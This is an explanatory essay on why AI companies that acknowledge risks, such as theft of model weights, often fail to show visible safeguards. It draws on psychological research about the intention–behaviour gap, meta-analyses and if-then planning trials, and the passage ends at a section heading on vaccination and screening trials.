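# Why recognizing AI risk so often fails to produce safeguards

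## From seeing a risk to acting on it: the basic ideas

The intention–behaviour gap is the shortfall between what people or groups decide to do and what they then do. Psychologists have studied it mainly in individuals, such as people who mean to exercise more or take a medicine on time. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a review of the field, estimates that people act on roughly half of their intentions. Something similar seems to happen in companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them say that the technology carries serious risks, yet the expected safeguards are often missing, partial or hard to find. It is uncertain how far individual psychology explains this, because a company is a different sort of actor from a person, and some companies that seem not to have acted have changed their minds or acted without telling anyone.

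The protection of model weights is one example. Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Apple signed in 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies agreed to give access to unreleased weights only to staff who need it for their jobs, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to keep the weights in a secure environment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and found no adequate evidence of any of these measures for eleven of the sixteen.

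That finding covers only public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to publish how they did it. A few also had little to protect, since they mostly do not develop models. The case therefore shows that companies can promise a safeguard without there being public evidence of it, but it does not explain why.

Governments still rely on promises of this kind. In September 2026, six AI firms and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) described the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

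### From recognition to visible results

Four things have to happen before an outsider can see that a company has dealt with a risk: someone recognizes the risk, someone with the authority decides on a response, people in the company carry it out, and some evidence of the response reaches the public.

Recognition is a belief, such as the belief that thieves could steal a model's weights and misuse them. An intention is a decision to act. Most smokers believe that smoking is dangerous, but many have not decided to do anything about it. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, define behavioural intentions as self-instructions or decisions to act, and distinguish them from goal intentions, which concern an outcome. "We will keep our weights safe" expresses a goal intention. "From March, only the twelve people on this list will have access to the weights" expresses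 a behavioural intention, and anyone with the access logs can check whether the company acted on it. The access rule is a safeguard, meaning a concrete measure that lowers a risk. Tests before release and rules that halt deployment are also safeguards, but a statement of concern is not.

On these definitions, the intention–behaviour gap covers only part of the distance between recognition and a visible safeguard. A company that acknowledges a risk but never decides to act on it has no such gap, because it never formed an intention. Researchers who study individuals can distinguish these cases by asking people beforehand what they intend, then sorting them into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Sheeran and Webb report that the gap is mainly due to the group who intend to act and then do not. Outsiders can rarely sort companies this way, because they see the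 public statement and whatever the company later publishes, but usually not the decisions and work in between.

### Where the chain can break

Sometimes nobody forms an intention to act. The White House commitments include a passage in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. A company could sign that without deciding on any specific act. Wang and colleagues doubted whether promises this general mean much, and asked what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy. Better evidence about the risk, a stronger incentive or a legal duty can bring about a decision. More precise wording also helps, because a promise that names the act and the evidence for it is hard to sign without deciding something. Help with planning is useless before that decision, because there is nothing yet to plan.

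Sometimes an actor forms an intention and then drops it. President Biden's executive order on AI imposed mandatory requirements, for example, and his successor's administration rescinded it. The new administration did this because it had different goals, not because anyone had forgotten the order or lacked the means to apply it. Individuals usually drop an intention because they have second thoughts at the moment of acting, often when a tempting alternative has turned up. One remedy is to make the decision harder to reverse, such as by writing it into a contract or statute. But dropping an intention is not always a failure, so whether it needs a remedy depends on the reasons. Sheeran and Webb argue that people need to be good at giving up goals that are futile or demand too much, and the same applies to a company whose safeguard turns out not to work.

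An actor may also keep its intention but fail to carry it out. All sixteen signatories had joined a body for sharing information about AI safety, as they had promised, but Wang and colleagues credited only seven with belonging to one that shares information about risks. A company may want such an exchange but be unable to create it alone, because its rivals have to take part. Some sharing may also have happened in private, so the example is consistent with this kind of failure but doesn't prove it. Individuals fail because they forget, miss a brief opportunity, or skip a preparatory step that the rest depends on. Practical remedies for these failures include a plan that ties a specific cue to a specific response, regular progress checks, staff and money, or a procedure that several companies follow together. Further argument about how serious the risk is would not help, because these actors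 already agree that it is serious.

Finally, a company may act on its intention where outsiders cannot see it. Insider-threat programmes are a plausible example. Anthropic was the only signatory whose publications indicated that it had one, but other companies may well run such programmes without saying so, because a detailed description would help an attacker. If so, those companies need only disclose what they do in a form that others can verify. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment. They also point out that, for each indicator on weight security, public documents showed at least one company meeting it, so some openness is evidently compatible with security.

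The missing evidence on model weights could come from any of these breaks, and the break very likely differs among the eleven companies on the list. Which remedy would help depends on the break. Demanding disclosure from a company that has done nothing will at best reveal its inaction, and a planning tool will change nothing at a company that has reversed its decision.

### What the statistics mean

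Much of the evidence on intentions consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. By the convention that Conner and Norman follow, an r of about 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. A correlation does not establish a cause. Someone who runs every Sunday will intend to run next Sunday and will then do so, and the habit may explain both. To test whether intentions change behaviour, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, try to strengthen the intention in one, and compare what the groups do afterwards.

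Such experiments usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary around their average). Suppose software teams run four safety tests per release on average, with a standard deviation of two, and teams that receive a reminder average five. Then d is (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that measured different things. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

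These values are hard to picture, and it helps to turn them into shares of people. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, describe a way to do this under a normal model, that is, on the assumption that people's scores follow a bell curve. Picture everyone as having some inclination to act, and suppose that a person acts when the inclination passes a threshold. The treatment moves the whole curve upwards by d standard deviations, so that more people clear the threshold:

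share acting in the treated group = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(share acting in the control group))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. If half of the control group acts, the threshold is at that group's average, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and the share of the treated group that acts is Φ(d).

| Effect size d | Treated group, if 50% of the control group acts | Treated group, if 10% of the control group acts |
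|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 56% | 13% |
| 0.36 | 64% | 18% |
| 0.66 | 75% | 27% |

The three values of d come from research on intentions. Conner and Norman report a pooled analysis of 47 experiments in which the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If behaviour had changed as much as intentions, 75% of the treated group would have acted, compared with 50% without treatment. The actual effect corresponds to 64%. In a smaller set of experiments on physical activity, behaviour changed by 0.15, which corresponds to an increase from 50% to 56%. The right-hand column matters when few people act to begin with, because the same d then adds fewer percentage points.

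Furukawa and Leucht checked the method against the records of 4,278 patients in ten trials of schizophrenia drugs, and its estimates fell within the observed range in 35 of 36 comparisons. This is good support for using the method on symptom scores. For a choice such as whether to adopt a safeguard, the bell curve is an assumption, so the percentages are only illustrations.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, describe most methods as variations on a weighted average. The most common weight is 1 divided by the square of a study's standard error, which measures how imprecise its estimate is. If a large study finds d = 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and a small one finds d = 0.8 with a standard error of 0.4, their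 weights are 100 and 6.25. The pooled estimate is then about 0.24, far closer to the large study's result than the simple average of 0.5 is.

An average can hide a good deal of variation, so researchers look for moderators, which are conditions that make an effect larger or smaller. The most consistent moderator for intentions is their stability over time. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people whose intentions shifted.

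Pooling cannot repair a biased set of studies. Studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that find none, and the resulting inflation of the estimate is called publication bias. The small study in the example above found 0.8, which is just large enough, given its imprecision, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Had it found 0.3, it might never have been published, and the pooled estimate would have left it out.

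DellaVigna and Linos (2022) measured the size of the problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run. These teams help governments encourage people to do things like take up a benefit, by means such as a reworded letter. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the units' complete records. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Psychology as a whole has a similar problem. When researchers repeated 28 earlier studies, the median effect fell from d = 0.60 to 0.15, according to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*. The causes included publication bias and analysts' freedom to try several analyses and report the one that worked.

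### Who is acting

An institutional actor is a person or group that decides or acts on behalf of an organization. It can be a staff member, a committee that votes on whether to release a model, or the company as a whole. Findings about individuals apply most easily to the staff member, who has a memory, a conscience and limited time like anyone else. They are harder to apply to a committee, because its members can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they agreed, and each may assume that a colleague will do the work. A company's intention, if the word applies at all, exists as a policy, a budget and a set of assigned duties. The people who make the decision seldom carry it out, and either group may leave before the work is finished.

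Many findings about how individuals act on their intentions depend on how a single mind works, so they may not transfer to companies. If-then plans help people partly by making the chosen cue easier to notice when it appears. A company has no attention of that kind. A rule such as "if a test gives this result, we delay the release" might still work, but only through other means, such as a named person with the power to stop the launch or software that blocks it.

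Companies have some advantages over individuals in carrying out intentions. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of participants forgot an intended act after a delay of five seconds, and 24% did when something else divided their attention. An organization can largely prevent this kind of forgetting with calendars and checklists. But organizations also have problems that individuals don't. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organizations, while noting that end-to-end encryption on Meta's own platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. One part of a company can carry out an intention that another part defeats, and asking any one employee about their intentions would not reveal this.

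The small number of companies is another obstacle. The nudge trials covered 23 million people, but only sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, so one company changing its mind shifts any percentage of them by more than six points.

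## Meta-analyses of risk perception, intention and behaviour in individuals

There are far more studies of individuals than there could ever be of AI companies. Psychologists have tested hundreds of times whether people who see more risk decide to act, and whether people who decide to act go on to do so. They have pooled the results in meta-analyses, most of them about health. The pooled effects are modest and depend on conditions that a warning about risk does not create by itself.

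### From risk to intention

Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, pooled experiments that raised risk appraisal significantly above a control group's level and then measured intentions or behaviour. Risk appraisal covers how likely and severe a harm seems, the fear or worry people feel about it now, and the regret or guilt they expect to feel later. Raising it changed intentions by d = 0.31 in 217 tests and behaviour by d = 0.23 in 93 tests. If people's tendency to act follows a bell curve, a d of 0.23 would raise the share who act from 50% to 59%, or from 10% to 15%.

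Those experiments all raised people's sense of risk, which many warnings fail to do. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of messages meant to encourage vaccination, whether or not the messages had raised anyone's sense of risk. Across the 29 interventions that could be pooled, the effect on risk appraisal was only 0.16. The effect on intentions was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −0.07 to 0.35, so the true effect could be zero. Thirteen of the 18 studies had reported a significant increase in vaccination or in the intention to vaccinate, so simply counting successes can be misleading.

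*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* shows the same weakness on a small scale. Researchers had about 370 people read either a more or a less threatening article. Perceived threat averaged 16.86 in one group and 16.53 in the other, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and intentions averaged 57.99 and 58.12. The experiment is poor evidence about strong fear, because the article produced hardly any, but it suggests that a message may add little when people already have a view of the danger.

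Risk appraisal has much larger effects when people also think they can do something about the danger. Psychologists distinguish response efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the harm, from self-efficacy, the confidence that one can carry it out. When experiments raised both of these along with risk appraisal, Sheeran, Harris and Epton found effects of d = 0.98 on intentions and d = 0.45 on behaviour, the largest in their analysis. An effect of 0.45 would raise the share who act from 50% to 67%. Risk appraisal also had larger effects when the experimenters made the recommended action less burdensome. These comparisons are between groups of experiments, which may also differ in other ways.

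One explanation is the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. According to *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions*, people who see a serious hazard and doubt they can manage it tend to try to reduce their fear instead of the hazard, while people who feel capable address the hazard itself. Suppose a security engineer at an AI company believes that a foreign intelligence service could steal the company's model weights and that no affordable control would stop it. On this theory, more evidence of the threat would do little to make the engineer act, but a control the engineer trusted might help a good deal.

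Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a much wider set of meta-analyses in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*. They ranked interventions by what each one targets, and those aimed at knowledge came last among the individual targets. Education about climate change altered emissions-related behaviour by d = 0.09. Information about vaccines multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.04, and correcting misinformation multiplied them by 0.94, where 1 means no difference. Pooled experiments on risk information and on fear gave effects of 0.20 and 0.14. Albarracín and colleagues call effects of this size negligible, while Sheeran, Harris and Epton call the similar effects they found small.

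The most effective interventions gave people access to the behaviour, for instance by making it easier or cheaper. Social support and material incentives came next. Legal and administrative sanctions ranked lowest among the interventions that work through people's surroundings. This ranking is for individuals, and a company with lawyers and a compliance budget may respond to sanctions quite differently.

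### How well intentions predict behaviour

Studies of intention and behaviour typically ask people to rate a statement such as "I intend to exercise twice next week" and later record what they did. In 2002, Sheeran pooled ten earlier meta-analyses of such studies, covering 422 studies and 82,107 people (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015, *Implementation intentions*). The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, which means that intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared).

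Conner and Norman report a lower average correlation between intention and behaviour, 0.42, from six meta-analyses that together contain 465 studies. At that level, intention accounts for 18% of the variation in behaviour. The individual meta-analyses range from 0.40 for health behaviours in general to 0.58 for driving. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41. These figures are modest, but Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, perceived risk or personality do.

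Correlations of this size still overstate how much behaviour could be changed by changing people's intentions. One reason is that past behaviour, like the Sunday runner's habit, may explain both the intention and the act. Researchers adjust for this with a partial correlation, which in effect measures whether people with stronger intentions went on to behave differently from others with the same past behaviour. In the 239 studies that made this adjustment, Conner and Norman's average falls from 0.42 to 0.22. Intentions then account for about 5% of the variation that past behaviour leaves unexplained.

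Adjusting for past behaviour may overcorrect. Researchers usually measure past and future behaviour with the same questions, which accounts for part of the agreement between the two. Conner and Norman make this point about attitudes, and it applies equally to intentions.

Behaviour can also shape the attitudes people report. Albarracín and colleagues suggest that people may rationalize what they already do when they state their attitudes. Measuring behaviour after attitudes or knowledge helps check for this effect. Financial knowledge correlates at 0.29 with sound financial behaviour overall, but at only 0.09 in studies that measured the behaviour after the knowledge.

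Even a correlation that was wholly causal would imply less than it seems to. If the relationship is a straight line and intentions cause all of it, then:

expected change in behaviour = correlation × change in intention

With a correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, raising intentions by one standard deviation would raise behaviour by about half a standard deviation. An intervention that raised intentions by half a standard deviation would change behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

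### Experiments that change intentions

The 47 experiments described earlier, which raised intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36, come from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006). The formula, which treats the correlation as causal, predicts a change in behaviour of 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. But treatments evidently also work by other routes, such as giving people more confidence, because behaviour still changed by 0.20 in 15 studies where the treatment hardly moved intentions (0.07). Subtracting those changes leaves a change in behaviour of 0.16 for a change in intention of 0.59, or about 0.27 per standard deviation, which is close to Conner and Norman's partial correlation. The calculation is rough, since the two sets of studies may differ in other ways, but it suggests that intentions do cause behaviour,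 with about half the effect that the raw correlation implies.

Two other results suggest that changing intentions changes behaviour. Experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 across studies. The change in intentions also statistically accounted for part of the treatments' effect on behaviour.

The results for exercise are weaker. *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain* (Rhodes and Dickau, 2012) pooled 11 experiments that raised intentions by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, and concluded that meaningful changes in intention appeared to produce "trivial changes in behaviour". *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found changes of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behaviour across 25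 reports, but behaviour changed by 0.59 for diet and only 0.29 for physical activity.

| Meta-analysis | Behaviour studied | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran, Harris and Epton, risk appraisal raised | Various | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Sheeran, Harris and Epton, risk appraisal and both kinds of efficacy raised | Various | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Webb and Sheeran | Various | 0.66 | 0.36 |
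| Rhodes and Dickau | Physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | Physical activity and diet | 0.64 | 0.41 |

McDermott and colleagues also examined which techniques were associated with larger changes. Giving general information about the consequences of a behaviour was associated with a larger change in intentions (0.85, against 0.54 without it) but not in behaviour (0.40 against 0.42). None of the 22 techniques they could test was associated with a significantly larger change in behaviour, though with so few studies they could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result on information matches Albarracín and colleagues' finding that explaining why something matters can win people's agreement without changing what they do.

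The way researchers chose the studies probably exaggerates the gap between intention and behaviour. The three meta-analyses of changed intentions kept only experiments in which intentions had changed significantly. McDermott and colleagues excluded 28 papers for failing to meet this condition and kept 25. This filter favours experiments in which chance raised measured intention, so it inflates the intention figure more than the behaviour figure. Reviews without the filter give smaller changes in intention, such as the 0.34 across 70 interventions that Conner and Norman cite. They also describe two reviews of persuasive messages, one of 317 studies and one of 702, in which the effects on intentions and behaviour were about the same size.

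The practical lesson is therefore more that intentions and behaviour are both hard to change than that the effect shrinks dramatically from one to the other. Programmes that try to change intentions often fail to change them much, and the figures of 0.66 and 0.36 come only from programmes that succeeded.

### Who intends and who acts

Sorting people into four groups, by whether they intended to act and whether they did, shows how many fail to follow through, which an average effect does not. Prestwich and colleagues report that in the studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening that Sheeran reviewed in 2002, a median of 47% of the people who intended to act did not. Among people who did not intend to act, a median of 7% did so anyway.

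Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, searched 2,865 records and found ten studies that compared people's intentions to exercise with what they did, using public health guidelines as the standard. The gap was 48%. This standard meant they could rule out trivial shortfalls, such as planning six sessions and managing five, as the explanation.

More recent data give a different split. In *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,670 students about regular exercise in their leisure time:

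| | Active | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to be active | 43% | 24% |
| Did not intend to be active | 8% | 25% |

In this student survey, 35% of those who intended to exercise were not doing so, and a quarter of those without the intention were exercising anyway. Both figures depend on the cutoff for intention, which was an average score of 4 on the survey's scale. The students reported their own current activity, so the survey does not show whether they later acted on their intentions.

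In the table, 49% of the students who were not active had intended to be. Someone who knew only that a student did not exercise would therefore have had about an even chance of guessing whether the student had never decided to exercise or had decided to and not followed through.

Researchers have also asked people why they did not follow through. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study of women who intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer but did not, 70% of whom said they had forgotten. In a study of exercise, 45% of those who failed to follow through said they were too busy. People may well prefer such answers to admitting that they lost interest, so the percentages are less reliable than the finding that there are several causes. Prestwich and colleagues group the causes into three: some people lack the ability, resources or opportunity to act; others forget or let a competing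 goal take over; and the rest miss their chance because they never worked out when, where and how they would act.

### When intentions hold

Conner and Norman summarize a review of 144 candidate moderators for physical activity, in which the stability of an intention over time had a significant effect on how well it predicted behaviour in 10 of 13 tests. Intentions to eat healthily that stayed the same over six months better predicted how people's eating had changed six years later. Sheeran and Webb add that people with stable intentions are better at resisting arguments against those intentions.

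Several other conditions may strengthen the link between intention and behaviour because they keep people from changing their minds. Conner and Norman describe a study in which certainty, past behaviour and anticipated regret all seemed to strengthen this link, and differences in the stability of people's intentions accounted for all three effects.

Intentions predict behaviour less well when the act takes more skill, money, time or cooperation from others. People in deprived circumstances act on their health intentions less often than better-off people do, possibly because the same act is harder for them. Perceived control moderates the link less consistently than actual difficulty does, perhaps because people misjudge how hard things are. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, strengthening people's intentions changed their behaviour more when they had more control over it.

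Conflict with other goals weakened the link between intention and behaviour in six of nine tests for physical activity. Goal priority, the extra importance and effort a person temporarily gives to one goal over others, strengthens the link. Unlike most moderators, it also has some experimental support, from trials that prompted people to put one goal ahead of the rest. Conner and Norman also report a study of eight protective behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as wearing a mask. Over two months, people with stronger intentions followed through more, but the strength of the intention no longer made a significant difference once the researchers accounted for the intention's stability, goal priority and goal conflict.

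Anticipated regret, the regret people expect to feel if they do not act, strengthened the link between intention and behaviour in four of five tests. One study compared several bases for intentions, including social norms and beliefs about benefits, and found that intentions based on anticipated regret best predicted changes in health behaviour. This held even after the researchers controlled for how stable the intentions were, which suggests that regret does more than keep intentions steady. In trials on using a sports centre and attending cervical screening, simply asking people how much they would regret not going strengthened the link between what they intended and what they did.

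Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on a person's own beliefs predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure. They also report that when an intention supports the way people want to see themselves, they become less likely to carry it out if others notice it. Having already received credit for being that kind of person, they feel less need to act. Both findings concern individuals, and they may not explain why a company lets a safety pledge lapse, even one it signed at a government's request and in front of cameras.

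Some experience with a behaviour makes intentions steadier and so more likely to lead to action, but once the behaviour becomes a habit, people do it whatever they intend. The effect of a changed intention also fades with time. Webb and Sheeran found larger changes in behaviour in studies that followed up within about 11 weeks than in studies that waited longer.

Most of the evidence on moderators is correlational. Researchers have seldom tried to make an intention more stable and then measured the effect. The counts of significant tests also have the same weakness as the count of successful vaccination studies.

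### Limits of the evidence

Health dominates this literature. *Beyond the cross-section* (2025) identifies two main ways of measuring the intention–behaviour gap: calculating the share of variation in behaviour that intentions explain, and sorting people into intenders and actors. Both come from health research, and researchers developed the second specifically for physical activity. Conner and Norman call the reliance on health behaviour a weakness of the field. The review of 702 studies on persuasive messages matched to their audience is somewhat reassuring, because it found similar effects for health, environmental, political and consumer behaviour.

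Many studies also rely on self-reported behaviour. This does not seem to have inflated the experimental results, since Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention usually had larger effects on objective measures of behaviour than on self-reports.

The choice of participants is a more serious limit. Only three of the studies McDermott and colleagues reviewed had recruited people whose intentions were weak to begin with. Experiments of this kind therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about people who already want to act, but little about people who see a risk and have not decided what to do.

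These studies looked at individuals, and most of the behaviours were things a person can do alone and benefits from personally, such as eating better or attending a screening appointment. AI safeguards often take many people months to build, and much of the protection goes to outsiders while the company bears the cost. Safe driving is a partial exception among the behaviours studied, because it also protects other people. But a driver who slows down loses a few minutes, whereas a company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival.

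## Trials of if-then plans in individuals

People sometimes fail to act on an intention because they forget it, or because they never decided when, where and how they would act. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, addresses both problems by tying a response to a specific cue, as in "If X happens, then I will do Y." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer set out the idea in 1993, and researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on it. On average, people who make such plans follow through more often than those who don't. But the estimated benefit has shrunk considerably since the first large review, and in the biggest trials outside the laboratory it ranges from nothing to a few percentage points.

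### How a plan changes what people do

An engineer at an AI company who intends to report safety problems found in testing could rely on that intention alone, set aside time in a calendar, or make an if-then plan.

| Form | Example | What remains to do at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I will report safety problems." | Notice a problem, decide whether it counts, choose a response and find a moment for it |
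| Calendar entry | "I will go through the test logs on Thursday at 4 p.m." | Remember the appointment, stop other work, and decide what to do about anything odd |
| If-then plan | "If a test run opens a network connection I did not expect, then I will file an incident report before starting another run." | Recognize the connection and start the report |

According to *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021), making an if-then plan keeps its cue easily accessible in memory, so the person notices it more readily when it appears. In laboratory studies, people remembered the cues in their plans better, and their attention went to those cues even when this made them worse at their current task. Making the plan also links the response to the cue, and the link lasts long enough for people to put the action off until later.

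When someone with an if-then plan meets the cue, the link between cue and response brings the response to mind, and they start without making a new conscious decision. People with such plans begin sooner, can begin while busy with something else, and find the response harder to hold back. Researchers call this strategic automaticity, because a deliberate choice made once produces a nearly automatic start later. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe it as delegating control over the start of an action to a situation. Only the start becomes easier, so an engineer whose plan prompts them to open an incident form still has to write the report.

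*A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) defines an if-then plan strictly, as a cue the person can perceive, a response the person can start at once, and an explicit link between the two. Calendar entries lack some of these features. The paper gives the example of planning to run on Thursday at 6 p.m. The runner has to watch a clock to notice the moment, and the run depends on earlier steps, such as packing shoes, that the runner may also forget. If-then wording does not guarantee these features either. "If I have time, then I will study" leaves the hardest decision unresolved, according to The Behavioral Scientist's online glossary.

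A response that starts almost by itself might lead people to persist when they should stop. Bieleke and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 240 students in all. The students had to pick a card of the right colour as fast as they could, and one correct card always appeared before the others. Choosing that card was the quickest way to reach the goal, but it had an unpleasant consequence. In one experiment, where the consequence was a burst of noise, students who had only a goal chose the early card 74% of the time in the first quarter of the session and 60% in the last, while those with an if-then plan went only from 72% to 70%. In another experiment, the early card cost them money. The share of early choices then fell from 60% to 39% in the goal group and further, from 72% to 31%, among those with a plan.

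Participants with if-then plans put up with a minor annoyance but gave up when the burden became serious. This suggests that plans help people who would otherwise forget or drift, but do little to keep people committed to an intention that has become burdensome. An engineer whose incident report would delay a product launch by a month faces a serious burden.

### How the estimates have changed

The first large review, Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65. With an effect of that size, if half of a group would act without a plan, 74% would act with one. The tests involved a little over 8,000 people, fewer than 100 per test on average, and selective publication distorts the results of small studies most.

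Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether a study measured thinking, feeling or behaviour. The overall average was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40), according to the summary in The Behavioral Scientist's glossary. The effect on behaviour was the smallest, at 0.27, which would raise the share of people who act from 50% to 61%, or from 10% to 16%. Behaviour is what matters for safeguards, so the drop from the 2006 figure is larger than the overall average suggests.

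The 642 tests include many plans that only loosely fit the strict definition. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects for plans in an if-then format. Melum and Martiny-Huenger report this result as 0.43, from 373 comparisons, but doubt that it applies to everyday settings. Sheeran and colleagues counted a plan as if-then only when they could retrieve its wording, which was easier for laboratory studies in which the researchers supplied the plan. In most applied studies people write their own plans, and journal articles seldom print them.

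Melum and Martiny-Huenger therefore ran a stricter test on one behaviour, eating fruit and vegetables. They kept only randomized trials in which the comparison group was also encouraged to eat more of them but got no help forming if-then plans. They removed ten articles whose procedures amounted to ordinary planning, and ended with 12 comparisons covering 2,399 adults. The planners reported eating 0.29 of a portion a day more than the others (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48). A portion is about 80 grams, so the gain is about 23 grams a day, against a recommended five portions. Every trial relied on self-reported intake, and people who have just written a plan to eat more fruit may well be inclined to report that they did.

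Estimated effects on diet as a whole have fallen in the same way as the overall figure. Three successive meta-analyses that Melum and Martiny-Huenger cite found effects on healthy eating of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and correcting for publication bias cut the last to 0.12. The researchers who found the 0.51 effect had warned that weak comparison groups might have inflated it.

Children seem to benefit about as much as adults. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, pooled 52 effects from 42 studies with 12,957 children and found an average effect of 0.31 (Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples). The effects were larger among younger children and, in some analyses, among children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In one of the experiments, children had to avoid pressing a key whenever they heard a tone,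 and a plan helped only those with ADHD. This fits the idea that plans make up for weak self-control. However, results varied a great deal between studies, and Breitwieser and Reinelt treat their comparisons between groups of children as exploratory.

### The voting trial

The largest trial concerned a single act on a fixed day. In the three days before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, had a telephone firm call registered Democrats who seldom voted in primaries. They randomly divided 287,228 people into four groups. Most received no call, and three groups of 19,411 each received a different script:

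- a reminder of the election and of the duty to vote;
- the same reminder, plus a question about whether the person intended to vote;
- the reminder and that question, plus three more, about the hour of the vote, the place the person would set out from, and their activity just before it.

According to official records, turnout was 42.9% among people who received no call, 42.8% in the reminder group, 43.4% in the group with the question about intentions, and 43.8% in the group with the planning questions. The planning script therefore raised turnout by 0.9 percentage points compared with no call, or nine voters per thousand people on the list.

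Accounts of the trial more often give a figure of 4.1 points, which is the estimated effect of a conversation about plans on someone who answers the phone. The callers reached only 23% of the people in the planning group. If the script changed nothing for those who never heard it, the group's whole gain of about 0.9 points must have come from that 23%, whose turnout would have risen by about 0.9 / 0.23 = 3.9 points. Nickerson and Rogers's own estimate of 4.1 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for household size. Its standard error is 1.7, so the plausible range runs from about 0.8 to 7.4. A campaign deciding whether to pay for the calls should expect a gain of about 0.9 points across everyone it tries to reach.

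It is also unclear how much of the gain came from planning. Among people whom the callers reached, asking only about intentions raised turnout by an estimated 2.0 points, and the trial was too imprecise to separate that effect from the effect of the planning questions. Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015) nevertheless wrote in *Beyond good intentions* that the planning questions made the calls more than twice as effective, comparing 4.1 points with the planning questions to 2.0 without them. The plausible range for the 2.0 estimate is about −0.9 to 4.9, which overlaps a good deal with the range for the 4.1 estimate, so the difference could be chance.

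The effect was confined to people who were the only eligible voter in their household. Their turnout was 42.7% with the planning script and 40.7% without a call. The script made no significant difference in households with two or three eligible voters. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters talk about the election and so already have a plan. In support, they found that people in one-voter households more often answered "do not know" to the planning questions. They had not predicted this difference between households, so it needs a second trial to confirm it. A later study, *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, noted that the finding that planning prompts raise turnout "has gone largely unreplicated".

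### Trials of vaccination, screening and exercise

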